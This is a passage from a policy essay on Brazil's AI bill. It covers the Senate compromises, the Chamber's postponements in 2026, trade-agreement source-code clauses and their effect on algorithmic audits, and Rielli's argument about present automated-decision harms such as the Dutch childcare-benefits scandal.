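Amin also complained that the definition of the assessment ignored benefits. The committee's definition, as Zanatta and Rielli report it, includes measures to increase a system's positive effects, and an assessment must cover benefits to fundamental rights. Companies don't have to weigh commercial benefits such as cheaper recruitment. Amin withdrew the amendment before the Senate voted.

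Gomes gave the best argument for lighter rules. He said his November text regulated more after the event and much less before it, and contrasted it with Europe's precautionary approach, which Mario Draghi's 2024 report had criticised as disproportionate and static. Regulating after the event makes sense when people notice the harm and somebody can undo it. A driverless car that keeps braking for no reason will soon attract complaints, but a hiring tool that drops women from the shortlist may run for years without drawing any, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected or how others fared.

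### Why Zanatta and Rielli still wanted it passed

When Gomes presented his final text to the committee, he said its supporters included FIESP (the São Paulo industry federation), Febraban (the banks' federation) and the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (a coalition of digital-rights groups). FIESP had sided with CNI against the unions over the rules for workers, and the final text left out most of those rules. The digital-rights groups could point out that Gomes had rejected Rogério's amendments, kept new rules on paying artists and journalists whose work trains AI systems, and left recruitment on the high-risk list.

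Regulators also kept the power to add high-risk uses, which Zanatta and Rielli call crucial. They mention a campaign to weaken this power, "possibly supported by the federal government", but give no evidence of that support. The power is also useful to industry, because Article 16 requires regulators to consult the public and analyse the regulatory impact before they classify new uses, and lets sector regulators list cases that do not count as high-risk. A bank regulator could bring credit scoring under the assessment rules, and another regulator could exempt some hiring software.

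Zanatta and Rielli supported the bill partly for defensive reasons. They thought the principles-based law that many companies had wanted would be ineffective, while the Senate's text at least had specific rules for excessive and high risks. They expected further attempts to remove the copyright section, loosen the high-risk rules and take away the authorities' power to intervene, so they urged both houses to pass the bill without setbacks.

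This was a sensible political judgement, because another year of bargaining could easily have produced a weaker text, and the Pontes draft had shown how much weaker it could be. Their confidence in the text itself is harder to justify, at least on impact assessments. One researcher told Brasil de Fato that the bill's controls were only "partially sufficient", because much had moved from binding rules to good practice. Nine months after the vote, Data Privacy Brasil was asking the Chamber to rewrite all three main articles on assessment.

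### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025. It went to a special committee chaired by Luisa Canziani, the deputy who had rewritten PL 21/2020 in favour of self-regulation.

Civil-society groups concentrated on the preliminary assessment. Data Privacy Brasil wanted it to be compulsory again and argued that companies would benefit from knowing early whether they needed a full assessment. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) made the same demand and said it would not affect innovation at all, because the bill exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. That is an overstatement, since a compulsory check at launch would still place some burden on companies, as the coalition partly admits by suggesting lighter requirements for small firms, but the burden of a short self-assessment should be small.

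Supporters of the bill also differed over who should write the detailed rules. CGI.br, the committee that oversees internet governance in Brazil, welcomed dividing the work among sector regulators, with the ANPD as coordinator. Data Privacy Brasil accepted that division but feared contradictory rules unless the ANPD issued its rules first. Data Privacy Brasil's submission lists Rielli only as a director, so it doesn't show whether she had second thoughts about the Senate's text.

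Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported on 9 June that Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber of Deputies, had postponed the vote on the AI bill. The deputies were still working on their text, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first because any bill the Chamber amends goes back to the Senate, which can reject the changes.

In July the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Startupi, which covers start-ups, described the delay as a problem for companies, which had no general AI law to plan around but already had to follow the electoral court's strict rules for the 2026 campaign. The bill was still pending on 1 October. If the present Chamber doesn't vote before the newly elected deputies take their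 seats in February 2027, the decision will pass to them.

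## Trade rules, present harms and the Global South

Even if the Chamber passes a strong AI law, a trade agreement could stop Brazil from applying parts of it. Rielli made this argument at the WTO in September 2023, on a panel about source-code clauses, which bar governments from requiring companies to disclose their software's source code. Once a country has ratified such a clause, its parliament cannot change it without the other parties' agreement.

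### Rielli's argument

According to the Digital Watch transcript, Rielli began by conceding that holding an algorithm to account doesn't always require access to its source code, and that the access people need depends on whether they are the general public, experts or a regulator. A rejected job applicant, for instance, needs to know why they were rejected. An auditor may need to run the system on test cases, and a regulator with a serious suspicion may need the code itself.

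Rielli said the trade clauses that ban demands for code are so broad that they can also cover algorithms and even APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. A ban on demanding code alone should do little damage if most accountability works without code, but a researcher who wants to test a hiring tool on a thousand invented CVs needs API access. Rielli didn't name a clause that covers interfaces, though, and the best-known ones don't mention them.

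She also said Brazilian officials working on AI regulation and those discussing trade agreements were not talking to each other. Sofía Scasserra of the Transnational Institute described similar gaps elsewhere in Latin America. The moderator, Melanie Foley, said US agencies were only starting to find out what their trade negotiators had been doing.

Brazil was relying on the exceptions in these agreements. Rielli said experience showed they were not enough, but she cited no case. According to Data Privacy Brasil's recap, Deborah James, the other panellist, said the exceptions fall short partly because trade tribunals have tended to put commercial interests first. She added that they serve regulators and courts acting after the event, leave out harms such as emotional manipulation, and cover only known risks.

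Brazil belonged to none of the large regional agreements with such clauses, but Rielli warned that signing one would "certainly hinder" the bill's accountability rules.

### One clause applied to a regulator

In their preview of the panel, *At the WTO Public Forum, Data Privacy Brasil and REBRIP will discuss*, Servilha, Pigatto and Rodriguez (2023) say the usual models are the CPTPP, a trade pact among Pacific countries, and the USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada. Article 19.16 of the USMCA bars member countries from requiring "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" owned by someone from another member, "or to an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The agreement defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result".

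The exception lets a regulator or court demand the code or algorithm "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

Suppose Brazil had accepted this wording and the ANPD asked an American developer for documents about a high-risk hiring tool:

| What the ANPD demands | Does the ban apply? | Does the exception help? |
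|---|---|---|
| The impact assessment and test results, such as shortlisting rates for men and women | Almost certainly not | Not needed |
| The ranking criteria and how much each counts | Arguably, as a "sequence of steps" | Yes, if the ANPD is examining this particular tool |
| The same details from every developer before launch | Arguably, and here they are a condition of sale | Doubtful, without a specific investigation |
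| Release of the same details to unions or researchers | Arguably | No, it covers only regulators and courts |

The Senate's text mostly requires the documents in the first row, so the trade rules would leave most of it intact. The bill Rielli defended in 2023 was more exposed because it gave everyone affected by a decision a right to the criteria behind it, and the exception doesn't help private individuals. The trade threat to the bill is smaller now than when she spoke, partly because the Senate has narrowed that right and so given up some of what she wanted to protect.

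The wording is also hard to apply to modern AI. A neural network's behaviour depends largely on numbers it learns in training, and it is unclear whether those numbers are source code, an algorithm expressed in source code or neither. Kristina Irion, a legal scholar, objected at a UN trade conference in December 2023 that source-code clauses also restrict rules that need access to code only indirectly, according to the automatically generated summary in dig.watch's *Projecting Digital economy rules on Global South's AI regulations* (2023). A compulsory audit before launch might be one such rule.

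### The case for source-code clauses

A government that can demand source code can also pass it to a local competitor. Companies fear having to give up their code this way to enter a market, and that fear has shaped trade policy. At the same UN session, Vitor Ido said that the US–China trade war had centred on allegations of stolen American intellectual property. Compensation is a poor remedy because nobody can make leaked code secret again. The clauses also bind both sides, so a Brazilian software exporter would get the same protection abroad.

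Rielli didn't address forced copying in her remarks. Her idea of layered access partly answers the worry, since companies have less to fear from a regulator that asks for code only as a last resort. Irion responded more directly that copyright and trade-secret law already protect source code, so further protection is excessive. This argument is only partly convincing, because those laws work best against competitors who steal code and help less when a government orders its disclosure by statute. A narrower clause could address this by banning forced transfers to competitors without restricting audits. Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* recommends revising or removing the clauses to balance business confidentiality with effective oversight.

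The EU's experience counts against Rielli's "certainly". Servilha and colleagues note that the EU has accepted such commitments in agreements with Japan and the United Kingdom. It still passed an AI Act that lets authorities see a high-risk system's source code when documents and tests have proved insufficient, which is close to the layered access Rielli described. But the EU is large enough to negotiate its own exceptions. If Brazil joined an existing pact such as the CPTPP, it would have to accept most of the text unchanged.

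### What has changed since 2023

In October 2023, six weeks after Rielli spoke, the United States withdrew its support for source-code rules in the WTO's e-commerce talks. Rishab Bailey, another speaker at the December session, said it had done so to keep room for regulating new technologies. Most participating countries settled on a text without a source-code clause in July 2024, but neither the United States nor Brazil endorsed it at the time. The United States returned to such rules in October 2025, when the Trump administration signed a trade agreement that bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over source code as a condition of doing business there.

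Rielli had also worried that Brazil was moving towards the American position on digital trade, but Brazil has since opposed the United States on at least one issue. In March 2026, it blocked a US proposal at the WTO to permanently ban customs duties on electronic transmissions, according to *Lula promulga acordo digital com o Mercosul após barrar proposta dos EUA* (Macia, 2026). The temporary ban, which WTO members had renewed repeatedly for almost three decades, lapsed, and the United States made a parallel pact with 18 other countries.

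Brazil has nonetheless taken on new digital trade commitments with its neighbours. In August 2026 President Lula promulgated an e-commerce agreement among the members of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Grupo Amanhã's *Entenda o acordo para facilitar comércio eletrônico no Mercosul* dates the agreement to 2021. The provisions Macia describes cover customs duties, consumer protection and the location of servers, but not source code. The rule on servers has a much wider exception than the USMCA's source-code clause. A country may depart from the server rule for any legitimate public policy objective, as long as the measure is not arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. A similar exception in a source-code clause would answer several of James's objections, though a trade tribunal would still decide what counted as legitimate.

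Mercosur's agreement with the EU also took effect in 2026, after 25 years of negotiation (Ríos 2026, *Acuerdo entre la Unión Europea y el Mercosur*). In September, *MERCOSUR–Unión Europea* (Carmini 2026) described its application as provisional. The agreement's e-commerce rules cover matters such as customs duties, electronic signatures and unsolicited marketing, and they contain no source-code clause. Mercosur's pact with Singapore deserves closer attention because Singapore has already accepted a source-code clause as a member of the CPTPP. Argentina's Senate ratified the pact in June 2026, according to *Mercosur Strikes Its First Asia Deal, and Singapore Is the Door* (Mann 2026).

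### Trade secrets at home

So far, Brazil's legislators have done more than trade negotiators to protect corporate secrecy. In July 2024 the Senate committee made protecting trade secrets one of the bill's principles, as DataGuidance's *Brazil* reported. Congress can undo this on its own, which it could not do with a treaty.

Rielli took up this domestic side of the problem in 2024, when she contributed to a policy brief with IT for Change, an Indian digital-rights organisation, for the think-tank group that advises the G20. The brief, which T20 Brasil published, argues that the first large platforms to collect data turned the knowledge drawn from it into private property and shut others out of the data itself. It disputes the assumption that stronger intellectual property rights necessarily produce more innovation. It proposes treating these rights, including trade secrets, as public policy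 that should balance rewards for innovators against the public's interest in shared knowledge. This goes beyond her WTO remarks, which were about checking AI systems for harm. A regulator can inspect a hiring tool in confidence and leave the company's property intact, but opening up the data behind it would affect the company's business.

She made a more concrete proposal with Bioni and Zanatta in *COP30*, an article on data centres that Data Privacy Brasil published on 24 November 2025, just after the UN climate conference in Belém. The government had proposed large tax cuts for data centres under a scheme called Redata. The three wanted associations that represent local communities to have a right to environmental information from any company building a data centre, whether or not it received the tax cuts. The company would have to disclose, for example, how much water the centre uses,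 where the water comes from and how this affects the people nearby. It could not refuse by claiming a trade secret, as they say Google did in Oregon. They wanted Congress to put these rules in a new chapter of the AI bill.

They base the right on the Escazú Agreement, a regional environmental treaty that Brazil helped negotiate but had not yet ratified when they wrote. They prefer the treaty's approach to that of environmental impact assessments, which they describe as centred on business and government and not necessarily open to the public. Bioni had previously co-written the study that presented Brazil's environmental assessments as a model for algorithmic ones. The two positions are compatible, because the earlier praise was for public hearings, which the article notes are not guaranteed. But the article gives good reason to expect little from an algorithmic assessment unless the people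 affected have rights of their own.

Secrecy is also easier to override for data centres' water and power use than for AI systems themselves. A competitor gains little from knowing how much water a data centre uses, while a ranking formula can be a company's main asset. The proposal is sensible for water and power, but it doesn't settle how much of a hiring tool the public should see.

### The G20 and the United Nations

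Data Privacy Brasil co-led the think-tank group's task force on digital transformation during Brazil's G20 presidency in 2024. Rielli, Bioni, Pigatto and a fourth signatory set out its aims in *Inclusive Digital Transformation in the T20*. They argue that digitising services does not by itself reduce inequality, and that governments should treat people as citizens with rights rather than as consumers. The task force would select policy papers from think tanks and pass their recommendations to the G20's working group on the digital economy. Because the article announces a programme, it contains few proposals of its own.

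The task force made more specific proposals, including the Data20, a permanent forum on data governance with a committee that would last through at least three G20 presidencies. According to Data Privacy Brasil's 2026 essay *Agenda-setting and networked influence in digital policy*, government representatives said the G20 lacked the resources for it, such as a permanent secretariat. The task force also helped unions, women's groups, civil society and think tanks agree on a joint declaration on AI. The business group took part in the talks but did not sign. Some participants had wanted softer language on developers' responsibilities, much as Brazilian industry did in the Senate.

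In *G20*, Pigatto, Karczeski and Paschoalini report a modest success: South Africa, which held the next presidency, adopted the task force's term "data justice", meaning fairness in how data makes people visible and represents them. Rielli did not sign this article or, as far as its published form shows, the 2026 essay. Data Privacy Brasil's part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was also institutional. It announced that it would attend with partners from the Global South and North and bring three priorities of its own.

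### Harms that have already happened

Rielli gave her view of existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, in one answer at the WTO. It followed a question about second-generation rights, which are social and economic rights such as housing, health, education and welfare. She said that talk of existential risk and generative AI contributes to a narrative that "kind of purposefully ignores or tries to conceal" harms that have already happened, and she gave two examples from welfare.

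The first was the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud, by early estimates, and ordered them to repay their benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. More than 60,000 people later applied for compensation. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, and the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. That December the country's data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory data processing.

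Rielli was careful to call this automated decision-making and "not just AI", but software was only part of the cause. Officials reviewed the applications the model had flagged, often without knowing why. The authority also applied the law so strictly that a parent who made a small mistake could have to repay a whole year's benefit, and no AI law would have made that rule less harsh. A right to an explanation would have helped parents contest the accusations. Human review wasn't enough when the reviewers had no explanation either.

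Her second example was Brazil's own welfare system, which she said automates several stages of its decisions, with some human involvement. She gave no figures or cases, but in a well-known one from 2020, the state technology company Dataprev checked applications for pandemic aid against government databases. Some people who had lost their jobs were refused because old records still showed them as employed.

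These cases show that automated decisions can ruin people's lives without any advance in AI. But they can't be used to judge how bad future harms could be, because newer systems can do things that a benefits model could not. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 noted that several developers had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That danger calls for testing and precautions before release, since a right to an explanation would not reduce it. A parent accused of fraud still needs such a right, because safeguards against biological weapons would not help in that case.

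A law can deal with both present harms and existential risk, as the Senate's text tries to do through its high-risk list and its rules on "systemic risk". Rielli offered no evidence that anyone was using existential risk to hide present harms, and the bill's history gives her little support, since business lobbying and a dispute about online speech weakened the text, not fear of human extinction. The dropped requirement that generative AI developers look for foreseeable risks would have been useful to people worried about either kind of harm.

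### What it means not to copy Europe

Rielli said the drafters' main concern was that the Brazilian proposal should not be a "mere translation" of what Europe was discussing. She reasoned that countries sometimes adopt foreign rules that make no sense in their own context and then cannot enforce them.

The Senate's version of the bill has much the same risk tiers as the EU's AI Act and also singles out general-purpose systems with systemic risk, so it doesn't support Rielli's claim if she meant that the bill had a different structure. Her claim is stronger on enforcement. The bill lets groups as well as individuals go to court, which suits a country where consumer organisations already bring such cases, and it divides supervision among existing regulators.

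The Senate narrowed the 2023 proposal's broad definition of indirect discrimination, the part Rielli tied most closely to Brazilian history. It kept the risk tiers taken from Europe, which have a practical advantage for a country that imports much of its software. A foreign developer that has already documented its hiring tool for European regulators can reuse much of that work in Brazil, which makes it harder to argue that Brazil's rules are too expensive to follow.
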